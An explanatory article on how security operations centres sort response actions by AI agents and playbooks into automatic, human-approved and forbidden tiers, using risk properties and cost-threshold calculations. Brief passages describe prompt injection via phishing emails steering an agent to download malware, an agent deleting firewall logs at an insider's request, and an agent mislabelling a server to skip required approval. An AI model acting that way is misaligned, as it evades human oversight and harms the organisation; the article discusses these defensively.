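# Automatic, human-approved and forbidden actions in security operations

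## Security operations and the three tiers of action

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Some organisations staff their own SOC around the clock, and others pay an outside company for the service. Software does much of the monitoring and some of the response, from looking up a suspicious web address to disconnecting a computer from the network.

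An organisation has to decide, before any attack, what its security software may do alone. A simple scheme has three tiers. The software may take automatic actions without asking anyone. It may propose approval-gated actions, which run only after an authorised person agrees. It may not take prohibited actions at all, even if it recommends them with high confidence. Sorting actions into these tiers is hard because an intruder can take over the network while the software waits for approval, but software that acts on a false alarm can stop a business from working.

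### One alert, from detection to action

A SOC analyzes events. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An incident is a much rarer occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system.

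Suppose an accounts clerk opens an emailed invoice, and the document starts a program that contacts an internet address no one in the company has contacted before. Two tools detect this. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the clerk's laptop, records what programs do, and can stop them or disconnect the machine. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers logs from across the organisation. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, describes it as a tool that takes in logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts. Here the SIEM matches the laptop's record with those of the mail server and the firewall, and adds an alert to the analysts' queue.

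The next step is triage, a first look to verify that an incident has occurred and estimate how severe and urgent it is. An analyst, or the analyst's software, checks who owns the laptop, whether the address appears on lists of known attackers' addresses, and who else received the invoice. If the program turns out to be a new invoicing add-in that nobody told the SOC about, the analyst closes the alert. If it is malware, the analyst moves to containment, which means limiting the attack's spread. The team then removes whatever the intruder left behind and restores the affected machines.

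The verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is harmless activity treated as an attack, such as when the SOC cuts off the clerk's laptop because of an add-in. A false negative is a real attack that the SOC treats as harmless or never notices. A false negative can begin long before anyone reaches a verdict. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's national cyber agency (ASD's ACSC), describes an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve login servers, which leaves the SIEM with a blind spot covering the other two.

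False positives are by far the more common problem. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them. The paper's figures for the share of alerts that are false range from 80 per cent in one passage to 99 per cent in another, so none of these figures is fixed. But at anything like those rates, a team cannot read every alert carefully, which is the clearest reason to let software handle some of them from start to finish.

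### Playbooks and agents

Two kinds of software can do the handling. The older kind is security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), a platform that connects the SOC's other tools and runs playbooks on them. A playbook is a predefined sequence of response steps for one kind of event. A playbook for suspicious email might extract the link, look it up, quarantine the message if the link is on a blocklist, and open a ticket if it is not. Someone writes every branch of a playbook beforehand, so a manager can read all of it before switching it on.

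An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its steps and uses tools to carry them out. Cyber agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on such systems, which New Zealand's agency, NCSC-NZ, published as *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, summarises the guidance as describing agents that interpret and reason about an issue, make decisions and take actions. Given the clerk's alert, an agent might start with the mail server or the laptop, then choose its next step based on what it finds there rather than follow a sequence written in advance.

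Agents are attractive because they are flexible. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a proof of concept that combines related alerts into one incident, predicts where the attacker may go next, checks each predicted path against the real layout of the network, and ranks containment options by policy and business impact. According to the paper, static playbooks are poor at distinguishing high-impact interventions from low-impact ones. However, no one can review an agent's path in advance, so limits that could be built into a playbook's steps must instead apply to each action the agent might attempt, in any order.

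Neither playbooks nor agents belong to a particular tier. A playbook can pause halfway through for human approval, and an agent can have permission to close alerts without it.

### What a SOC can do about an alert

"Response" covers everything from reading a database to turning off the network. The table runs roughly from mild to drastic.

| Response action | What it does |
|---|---|
| Add context | Looks up a machine's owner, an address's reputation or earlier alerts, and changes nothing |
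| Close an alert | Records the activity as harmless and ends the investigation |
| Quarantine an email | Moves a message out of people's mailboxes into a holding area |
| Block an address | Stops traffic to or from a particular internet address |
| End a session | Signs a user out, so that whoever was using the session has to sign in again |
| Disable an account | Keeps the user, or an intruder with the user's password, from signing in |
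| Isolate a machine | Cuts almost all of its network connections |
| Restore or wipe a server | Replaces its contents from a backup, or erases them |
| Shut down a network | Disconnects every machine on it |

The order is only approximate. Closing an alert can leave a real attack uninvestigated if the verdict was wrong, even though the action seems mild because nothing stops working.

Isolating an ordinary laptop is a fairly mild action. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the documentation for its EDR product, an isolated machine loses the network but keeps its link to the security service, so analysts can keep monitoring it and can release it with a button. However, machines that reach the internet through a web proxy might not recover from full isolation, and isolating a server that hosts virtual machines (several simulated computers sharing one physical one)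 blocks traffic to all of them. The same command can inconvenience one clerk or stop a dozen services, so an action's tier has to depend on its target as well as its type.

### Three tiers, and what sets the third apart

Recent designs for security agents draw the line between automatic and human-approved actions in similar places. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), the agent may take reversible containment measures once a second AI component, the Critic Agent, has validated them, while irreversible changes to the network wait for a human operator. The reversible measures still count as automatic because software validates them. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) requires no approval for lookups, triage and summaries, and uses two levels of human approval for other actions. Reversible containment and other medium-impact steps need an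 analyst's countersignature. Actions that are severe, are hard to reverse or affect customers need explicit approval from a named person, with a recorded justification. The main agent assigns each action to its tier, so if it misjudges an action, it may also misjudge whether to ask for approval.

That scheme also has three tiers, but they are all levels of permission, with no forbidden actions. Some prohibitions apply only to automation. Alert Logic, a security company, offers customers automatic isolation of machines, and its manual, *Configure Simple Response for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, includes an optional step in which the customer lists machines the automation must not isolate. An analyst can still isolate those machines by hand. Other prohibitions also apply to people, such as a rule that neither people nor software may rewrite the audit log.

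A prohibition is meant to hold however well the software has performed, whereas a sliding scale lets autonomy grow with trust. Mohsin and colleagues calculate the proper degree of autonomy, A, as A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where C is the task's complexity, R its risk, T the analysts' trust in the system, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. All values run from 0 to 1. For the most complex and risky task possible, with both weights at 0.5, autonomy equals trust, so trust of 0.9 gives autonomy of 0.9. At full trust, autonomy is complete however high the risk. Under this formula, software that performed well for long enough could be allowed to wipe the company's most important server without human approval.

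### In the loop and on the loop

Approval-gated actions keep a person in the loop, so the software stops and waits for approval before it acts. A person on the loop watches the software act and can halt or reverse what it does. When people are out of the loop, they only audit the results later.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are used inconsistently. Mohsin and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, from fully manual (Level 0) to fully autonomous (Level 4), and class both Levels 2 and 3 as "on the loop". But at their Level 2, a SOAR platform asks an analyst before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account, which would ordinarily count as human approval. At Level 3, the software deletes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates machines while analysts supervise. A simple test is whether the action still runs if the person does nothing. It does when the person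 is on the loop, but not when they are in the loop.

An action with someone on the loop is still automatic, and the supervision is only as useful as the supervisor's chance of noticing a problem in time. It helps more when the action takes an hour to do harm than when the harm takes seconds or the supervisor is asleep.

It also matters who can approve an action. NIST tells organisations to document which roles can disconnect or shut down equipment, and notes that senior leadership may have authority over high-impact steps such as shutting down or rebuilding critical services. The analyst on shift may be able to approve isolating a laptop but not anything larger.

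### Ransomware at 3 a.m.

One example illustrates the hard cases. At 3 a.m., a detection tool reports signs of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The signs are on three machines: an office laptop, the payroll server and a domain controller, which manages logins for the whole network. One analyst is on duty, and the manager who can authorise a shutdown is at home.

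The hour is realistic. In Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 cases handled by the security company's responders, attackers launched 88 per cent of ransomware outside business hours, though nights and weekends make up about 70 per cent of the week. Start times provide stronger evidence. Across a longer run of 321 cases, 37 per cent of attacks with a known start time began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with the 17 per cent expected from an even spread.

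A program on the laptop is rewriting hundreds of documents in scrambled form. This is the strongest evidence of the three, though a legitimate encryption or archiving tool could look similar. At worst, isolating the laptop would disrupt its owner's morning.

Someone has used a built-in Windows tool on the payroll server to delete stored backup copies. *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist for victims from the US cyber agency CISA, lists that tool among those attackers commonly misuse to prevent recovery. Administrators also use it for routine maintenance, often at night. Isolating the server would protect the salary records, but it could also stop salaries from being paid if the pay run is due. Restoring the server from backup at 3 a.m. would be premature, because CISA warns that the compromise will continue unless responders look for earlier malware before rebuilding.

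A new account in the domain controller's group of administrators with power over every machine may belong to a contractor working at night or to an intruder. An intruder with that access is a grave threat, because a domain controller holds every user's credentials and has connections to most of the network. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breached a domain controller in more than 78 per cent of human-operated attacks, and that in more than 35 per cent it was the main machine spreading the ransomware. Microsoft sells protection against such attacks, but in Sophos' cases, too, attackers went after the login system early, first trying to reach it a median of 3.4 hours after getting in.

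To decide what software should do on each, it helps to apply a requirement from *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for testing security agents. An agent has to justify containment by its effects on data, availability and business continuity, and also predict what will happen if no one acts. For the laptop the comparison is easy, and automatic isolation looks right. But CISA advises isolating machines in a coordinated way, because an intruder who notices one of them vanish may launch the ransomware everywhere else. In the same checklist, CISA tells victims to take the network offline if several systems appear affected. Three machines might count as several, so the most drastic action in the table could be the correct one, though few managers would want software to take it without approval.

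The domain controller is the worst of the three cases because isolating it unnecessarily and failing to isolate it during an attack can both do serious damage. If the software cuts it off completely, staff arriving at eight may be unable to sign in to anything. But an intruder who still has access to it can use it to encrypt hundreds or even thousands of machines within minutes, Microsoft estimates. The software could instead disable the new account, although in one attack Microsoft describes, the intruder had created two such accounts and still had one in reserve after the defenders' software contained the other. It could also block only certain kinds of traffic to and from the domain controller, a partial containment meant to keep logins working. Whether it should do either before the manager answers the phone depends on how often it is wrong and how long the manager takes to answer.

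## What makes a response action risky

Isolating a laptop may be safe when isolating a domain controller is not, even though the command is the same. Five properties account for most of the difference in risk. The first is reversibility, which is how quickly and completely people can undo the action and its consequences. The second is blast radius, which is how many people, systems and services the action affects if it is wrong. The third is criticality, which is how much the organisation depends on the machine or account. The fourth is whether the action destroys evidence that investigators need. The fifth is how easily an attacker can provoke the action and so use the defenders' own software against them.

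Blast radius and importance usually rise together, but not always. Blocking a popular video site affects everyone in a company but harms hardly anyone's work. Isolating a single computer can do more harm if it is the only one that displays a hospital laboratory's results, because a surgeon may be waiting for them. NIST suggests ranking incidents by asset criticality, functional impact and recoverability, among other factors. Although NIST intends these factors for attacks, they also suit responses, because isolating a machine by mistake can stop a service as thoroughly as an intruder can.

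### Undoing the command and undoing the harm

Undoing a response action may not undo the harm it caused. Security products tend to treat reversibility as a feature of the command. Microsoft tells analysts that they can reconnect an isolated device at any time, which makes isolation look like one of the safest actions a SOC can take, but releasing a device only restores its connection. If software isolates a hospital workstation while a nurse is checking a dose, the patient has to wait, even if an analyst releases the workstation within seconds of noticing. If the payroll server is offline when the bank's deadline passes, salaries arrive late even if the server is soon reconnected.

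In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build, defend and test software, an accountable person defines in advance an "action envelope", the class of actions that software may take at machine speed. Every action in it must be reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate. Isolating the payroll server for an hour might pass that test on a Tuesday when the pay run is on Friday, but would fail it twenty minutes before Friday's deadline. The time must be counted from when the software acts, because no one can reverse a mistake before discovering it, and with one analyst on duty at 3 a.m., discovery may take much longer than the reversal.

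Isolating a device can be hard to reverse. According to Microsoft, a device that sends all its traffic through a virtual private network cannot reach the company's security service once it is isolated. If an isolated device stops responding, analysts can download a script to force its release, but the script runs only on Windows, works only on that device and expires after three days. Isolation can also take effect late. If the device is offline, the service keeps trying for up to three days, so a command that software issues on Friday night could cut off the clerk's laptop on Monday morning, when an analyst may already have decided that the alert was false.

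Few designers measure whether reversals work. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, did so for the related problem of repairing web services that fail without being attacked. They injected five kinds of fault into a test application, 100 times each, and let a language model choose the repairs. When the model's repairs ran directly and a health check then failed, rollback succeeded only 55 per cent of the time. With GuardedAct, their system that simulates each repair before allowing it, rollback succeeded 90 per cent of the time, so one in ten still failed even though no one was trying to sabotage the test system.

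Most response actions can't be labelled simply as reversible or irreversible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades the reversibility of twelve classes of action for AI agents at financial firms. Drafting a memo for a person is fully reversible, closing a case is "semi-reversible", blocking a payment card is "partially reversible" and notifying a customer is hard to reverse. Blocking a card is similar to locking an account. The bank can unblock the card in a minute, but that doesn't help a customer who has already been stranded at a petrol station.

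### Evidence

Wiping the payroll server and restoring it from a clean backup would remove the malware, but also the traces of how it got there. Isolating the server preserves much more evidence because the machine keeps running. With Microsoft's product, analysts can collect an investigation package that includes a Windows machine's active network connections, running processes, recently looked-up addresses and security log. Shutting the machine down would lose much of the live information. Even isolation breaks most of the connections, so a well-designed playbook collects the package first if there is time.

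Responding quickly often conflicts with preserving evidence. NIST advises weighing quick recovery against the need to watch the attacker or investigate more thoroughly when choosing a response. An earlier NIST handbook, which AWS summarises for its customers, lists evidence preservation and service availability as separate criteria for choosing how to contain an incident.

Loss of evidence needs to be assessed separately from disruption because some actions destroy evidence without disrupting anything. The joint guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners includes a scenario in which an organisation gives an AI agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to update every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both without stopping any service or alerting any user. Counting only affected services would make the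 deletion look harmless, even though the logs may be unrecoverable.

### Actions an attacker can provoke

An attacker who knows the detection rules can trigger false positives deliberately, choosing the time and the target. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary days doesn't account for this.

If software disables any account after ten wrong passwords, anyone who can guess a username can lock its owner out. At 3 a.m., this hardly matters for an accounts clerk, who is asleep and can have the helpdesk fix it in the morning. It could be serious for the engineer on call, who may be the only person able to repair whatever the attacker breaks next.

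Requiring stronger evidence makes this trick harder. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a published template for security teams, requires several high-confidence alerts, such as failed logins followed by a successful one from an unusual place, before software disables an account. An attacker would need the password to fake that pattern, and in that case disabling the account is probably right.

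But stronger evidence does not always help, because an intruder can sometimes supply it. Before isolating a machine, the same template requires a severe alert, such as confirmed ransomware, and a file that Google's threat-intelligence service rates as malicious by a wide margin. Innocent files will rarely meet that standard, but an intruder who already controls a machine could easily meet it by running old, well-known malware there. The software would be correct that the machine was compromised, yet the intruder would have decided which machine went offline and when. That gains the intruder nothing if the machine is a laptop, but taking the server that handles customers' orders offline could be the purpose of the attack.

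The risk depends largely on what the trigger starts. In *SENTINEL-RL*, an alarm goes off when one machine makes more than 25 logins in ten seconds, and anyone who controls a machine can cause that. But the alarm starts an investigation rather than a containment action, so an attacker who triggers it mostly wastes the system's time.

Attackers can also hide instructions in the emails and other outside material that an AI agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. NCSC-NZ and its partners describe phishing emails whose hidden instructions cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An attacker could use the same technique to make an agent disable an account.

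### One command, several tiers

The three machines in the ransomware example show how far the risk of one command can vary.

| Isolating the machine | Office laptop | Payroll server | Domain controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the command | Usually quick | Usually quick | Slow if the analysts' own logins depend on it |
| Harm that remains afterwards | A lost morning | Late salaries, if a pay run is due | Hours of lost work across the company |
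| Blast radius | One person | Everyone on the payroll | Almost everyone who signs in |
| Importance | Low | High near payday | High at all times |
| Ease of provoking | Easy, since its owner opens email from strangers | Harder | Harder, but worth an attacker's effort |
| Sensible tier | Automatic | Approval-gated | Approval-gated at the least |

The table has no row for evidence because isolation leaves all three machines running. The payroll server's entries would be different on the day after payday, when isolating it automatically might be reasonable.

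Microsoft's product already adjusts its response to the machine being targeted. When its automatic defences flag a domain controller as spreading an attack, they identify the machine's role and block only certain ports and directions of traffic, so that it can keep working. The product treats servers that translate internet names or assign network addresses the same way. It also warns analysts before they cut off a router that other machines use to reach the network.

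Other designs sort actions mainly by type. AiSOC's *L0–L4 Automation Maturity*, the documentation for an open-source security tool, assigns each type a blast radius. Posting a message to the team is minimal, quarantining a file is low, blocking an address or resetting a password is medium, and isolating a machine or disabling a user is high. The organisation then picks a level from L0 to L4, which sets how large a blast radius an action can have before the software needs approval.

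This scheme is easy to understand and audit, but it gives the clerk's laptop and the payroll server the same rating. The target can affect the decision only at L4, the top level, where a high-radius action runs automatically if it matches an entry on a list of approved combinations. Entries don't have to name a target, so a careless one could approve isolating any machine. At L3, the software may reset anyone's password, including the on-call engineer's during an outage.

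The rules in *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* start from the type of action too, but most of their detail concerns the target:

| Action | Evidence the software needs | Left alone by the automation | Needs a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | A severe alert, plus a file or address with a bad reputation | Servers on a do-not-isolate list | Production and high-value machines |
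| Block an address | For example, several machines contacting it suspiciously | Approved addresses and those of critical partners | Addresses tied to business-critical services |
| Disable an account | Several strong alerts, plus unusual behaviour where a baseline exists | Listed accounts that run essential software, with some exceptions | Administrators, and executives on a protected list |

Every row contains all three tiers, which seems to me the right way to write such a policy. The template is only an illustration, with hypothetical lists and no test results. AiSOC's documentation reports how customers use the product, but that information comes from the project itself.

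Lists of important machines also go out of date. The template suggests reviewing its criteria quarterly, so a server that goes into service the week after a review could be unprotected for three months. This week's on-call engineer won't be on a list of executives, and is protected only if the rule for administrators applies. The joint guidance describes a related problem with permissions. If a system checks them only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid. A target's importance likewise needs to be checked each time the software proposes an action.

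### Turning risk into a number

Mohsin and colleagues combine these properties in a formula, A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk, T is trust, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. With both weights at 0.5, trust of 0.9 gives even the most complex and risky task an autonomy of 0.9, which is where Level 4, "fully autonomous", begins in their table of levels. At that level, the software stops sophisticated ransomware from spreading and starts the recovery, and people audit its decisions periodically.

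Trust is calculated as T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U), where E is the quality of the system's explanations, P is its past performance, U is its uncertainty, and the three weights add up to 1. With equal weights, E = 1, P = 0.9 and U = 0.2 give T = 0.9. The formula does not include the consequences of a wrong action. Unless someone keeps a separate score for each kind of target, a good record on laptops counts fully toward trust when the software proposes an action on a domain controller.

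The treatment of complexity causes another problem. Wiping a server is a very simple task, so C = 0. If R = 1 and trust is only 0.5, autonomy is 1 − (0.5)(0.5) = 0.75, which falls in Level 3, where software acts on its own and analysts supervise. Software that the analysts only half trust could therefore wipe the server without their approval.

No choice of weights lets the formula prohibit an action, because a prohibited action needs A = 0 at every level of trust and full trust always gives full autonomy. An organisation could still use the formula sensibly if it removed forbidden actions first. Mohsin and colleagues' examples are also more cautious than the formula. They assign autonomy of only 0.1 to 0.3 to investigating an attack that exploits a previously unknown flaw.

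They tried their wider framework in a simulated maritime port with 55 virtual machines, where an AI assistant called CyberAlly worked alongside the defenders in war games. CyberAlly mostly operated at Level 2, needing approval for major actions, and gained more freedom as analysts came to trust it. It sometimes blocked things by mistake, and analysts reversed the blocks. The team's account of the exercise provides evidence about a supervised assistant but does not test the formula, because it does not calculate A for any of CyberAlly's actions.

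*AgentSOC* ranks response actions by the score α × containment − β × business impact, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.3 in its demonstration. In that demonstration, an intruder has used a finance analyst's stolen password to log in to a workstation and move towards a database server. Isolating the workstation scores 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.599, disabling the analyst's account scores 0.498, and only monitoring scores 0.105.

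This is better than ignoring business impact, but with these weights even the worst possible disruption subtracts only 0.3 from the score. If isolating the database server had the same containment value of 0.92 and the maximum business impact of 1, it would score 0.344, more than three times as much as monitoring. The score also has no term for reversibility. AgentSOC's main protection is a separate check that sends plans with a high projected impact to an analyst. That check depends on the impact estimates, which in the demonstration came from simplified rules of thumb. The demonstration consisted of one incident on an artificial network of 50 nodes, and the response actions were dry runs.

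Of these systems, only GuardedAct tested a combined measure of blast radius and reversibility on actions that really ran. Cai and colleagues estimate blast radius, B, by simulating the action and adding up the services it would degrade, with busier services weighted more. They calculate a "rollback confidence" of 1 − (B/Bmax)(1 − r), where Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs being considered and r is how reversible that type of repair is. The value of r is 0.90 for undoing a configuration change and 0.10 for restarting a service. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically.

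A restart with 40 per cent of the largest blast radius scores 0.64 and runs automatically. At 50 per cent it scores 0.55 and goes to a person for approval. Undoing a configuration change never scores below 0.9, so it always runs automatically, however many services it affects. This is safe only if r covers the consequences as well as the command. Measuring blast radius against the other candidates also has an odd result when the model proposes a single repair, because B then equals Bmax and the blast radius no longer affects the score.

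The language model's repairs degraded 25.6 per cent of previously healthy services when they ran directly, compared with 5.2 per cent under GuardedAct, which sent 35 per cent of actions to people. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the harm but increased the share of actions needing a person from 5 to 80 per cent. The tests covered only ordinary faults in a single test application. The simulation also relies on a complete map of service dependencies, and the formula does not account for an adversary who wants the repair to happen.

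*SENTINEL-RL* uses no score and classifies actions only by whether they are reversible. It counts quarantining an email or ending a session as reversible, and wiping data as irreversible. It also puts disconnecting a machine in the irreversible tier, although Microsoft's customers can release an isolated machine with a button. Either label is defensible, since the command can be undone but its consequences may not be, but the paper does not explain its choice. It also requires a rollback script for every proposed action, though it is hard to see how a script could restore wiped data. Its tiers let reversible containment run automatically, but other passages require human approval for any change to the infrastructure.

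No test results support these rules. The paper's experiments measured how fast the system loads data, raises alarms and produces recommendations, and how well it detects attacks. On eight days of unseen login records, 91 per cent of the activity it flagged was malicious, and it caught 87 per cent of the malicious activity. The part of the system that learned from experience chooses among five actions, of which four gather information and the fifth gives a verdict, so its accuracy is not evidence that the system can contain an attack safely.

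### Who sorts the actions

In their joint guidance of May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including NCSC-NZ, state that the people who design or operate an AI system must determine when it needs human approval, and must not delegate that decision to the system. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture* does not meet this standard because it has the main agent assign each action to a tier.

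The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system should hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it, and agents should run in an environment where they cannot write to logs. The agencies also suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that both the agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. They also call for explicit "do-not-do" rules, which a sliding scale of autonomy cannot provide.

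How much of this applies to a SOC is debatable. The agencies say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out most containment by agents, but much of the agencies' advice about approvals would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in high-stakes actions. They do not say whether isolating a machine is low-risk or high-stakes, and the answer depends largely on the machine.

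An agent can also follow the rule about who decides and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the SOC's managers require an agent to get approval before it isolates a production server, but let it work out which machines are production servers. If it mistakes the payroll server for a test machine, it will isolate the server without asking, and by its own classification it will have complied with the policy. To prevent this, the machine's label has to come from an inventory that people maintain and the agent cannot edit.

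## Error costs and the threshold for acting without approval

A good inventory can show that the software is about to isolate the payroll server, but how strong the evidence of an attack should be first depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If an organisation can estimate these costs even roughly, a short calculation gives a threshold for each action and target, which is the probability of attack above which acting without approval costs less, on average, than asking a person or doing nothing.

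### Acting or doing nothing

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, given the available evidence. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm, such as late salaries. (This is not the C for complexity in Mohsin and colleagues' formula.) Let L be the loss that prompt action avoids if the attack is real. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost, meaning its average over many similar alerts, is (1 − p)C. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pL. Acting is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so acting beats doing nothing when

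p > C/(C + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, it is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the same formula and ratio, but to decide whether to escalate an alert for investigation or close it, so a false alarm wastes only an analyst's time. Taking a server offline because of a false alarm costs far more, so that action needs a higher threshold.

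### Asking first

The software can also ask for approval. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right, that a review costs h, and that the delay forfeits a share d of L. Asking then costs h for every alert, plus dL if the attack is real, for an expected cost of h + pdL. Acting at once beats asking when pdL + h > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > (C − h)/(C + dL)

Asking, in turn, beats doing nothing when p > h/((1 − d)L).

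The table applies these formulas to two machines, using invented dollar figures. In both cases, a review costs $50 (h = $50) and a fifth of the avoidable loss occurs during the delay (d = 0.2).

| | Office laptop | Payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolating it wrongly (C) | $500 | $200,000 |
| Loss that prompt isolation avoids (L) | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Asking beats doing nothing above | 0.13% | 0.006% |
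| Acting beats doing nothing above | 1% | 17% |
| Acting at once beats asking above | 4% | 50% |

For the laptop, the last row is (500 − 50)/(500 + 10,000), or 4.3 per cent. For the server, it is (200,000 − 50)/(200,000 + 200,000), or just under 50 per cent.

Suppose p is 30 per cent for both machines. For the laptop, the expected cost is $350 for isolating it at once and $3,050 for asking first. For the payroll server, the expected cost is $300,000 for doing nothing, $140,000 for isolating it at once and $60,050 for asking first. A rule that compared isolating only with doing nothing would lead to isolating the server, at more than twice the expected cost of asking first.

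This gives two thresholds, and people decide the cases between them. Handing uncertain cases to a person has a long history in machine learning, but *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes that organisations still lack practical guidance on where to set the thresholds.

For the payroll server, the $50 fee has little effect on the threshold compared with the delay. If a slow answer from the manager raises d to 0.6, the threshold for acting at once falls from 50 to 25 per cent. If the manager answers only after the damage is complete, asking is no better than doing nothing, so d = 1 and the threshold is 17 per cent.

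A fixed threshold is wrong when many cases are waiting for review. In the model in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), each case sent to an expert delays later ones, so the best threshold changes with the backlog. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) reaches a similar result and suggests looking up the threshold in a table based on the current queue. Neither model is specific to security, where an adversary can lengthen the queue on purpose. An intruder who flooded the analysts with alerts would lower the threshold at which the software isolates servers without approval.

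Rationing reviews is safer than letting the queue grow. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, proves that reviewers with limited capacity should take the cases where review saves the most. With p at 30 per cent, reviewing the payroll alert saves almost $80,000 over acting at once, while reviewing the laptop alert loses money.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

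Now suppose the reviewer approves action for a share s of real attacks and, wrongly, for a share f of false alarms. An attack that the reviewer rejects costs the full L, one that the reviewer approves costs dL because of the delay, and a wrongly approved action costs C. The expected cost of asking becomes h + p(1 − s + sd)L + (1 − p)fC, and acting at once is cheaper when

p > [(1 − f)C − h] / [(1 − f)C + (1 − s + sd)L]

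*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate incidents, estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks and reject 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. The better ends of these ranges give s = 0.9 and f = 0.2. With these values, the threshold for isolating the payroll server without asking falls from 50 to 36 per cent, and the laptop's from 4.3 to 2.4 per cent.

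The reviewer's errors also raise the lower threshold. With a perfect reviewer, it was worth asking about the payroll server even if the chance of an attack was one in 16,000. With this reviewer, asking is better than doing nothing only if the chance is above about 5 per cent, because the reviewer would wrongly approve action on one false alarm in five, and each such mistake costs $200,000. Reviewer errors therefore narrow the range in which approval is worthwhile from both ends. If the reviewer approves everything, the range disappears, because the organisation makes the same mistakes as it would by acting at once and also pays for the delay.

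The values of s and f have to describe the alerts that reach the reviewer, which may be harder than average. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* includes a break-even test, under which sending a set of cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the software on those cases. An analyst who sees only the software's summary may well fail that test.

If an action is easy to reverse, the software can act first and ask afterwards. Suppose a perfect reviewer releases the machine after a share c of C has accrued. The expected cost is h + (1 − p)cC, which is lower than the cost of asking first when p > cC/(cC + dL). A week before payday, c might be 0.1 for the payroll server, which gives a threshold of 9 per cent. An hour before the bank's deadline, c is close to 1 and the threshold is back at 50 per cent.

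### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

A threshold is useful only with a realistic p, which is easy to confuse with the detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events, on a network where one event in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 events, it flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts are real, so p is about 9 per cent.

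At that probability the software should isolate the laptop, since 9 per cent is above the 4 per cent threshold, but should ask for approval before isolating the payroll server. Ten of every eleven laptops it isolated would be clean, however. Many managers would object to that, perhaps rightly, because an employee's fifth wrongful isolation in a month probably does more harm than the first.

Ignoring how rare attacks are is an example of the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates its consequences for security with a site of a few tens of workstations that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches both and flags one in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it instead flags one in 1,000 harmless events, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and only 2 per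 cent of its alarms are real.

Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does. His figures were assumptions, but the same limit applies wherever attacks are rare. In the example above, catching every attack instead of 99 per cent would raise p only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 50 per cent.

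If a second detector as accurate as the first also flags the event, and its errors are independent of the first one's, p rises from 9 to about 91 per cent. This is the best argument for playbooks that require several alerts before they disable an account. However, two rules that both react to an unfamiliar invoicing add-in are not independent, so their agreement adds little. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

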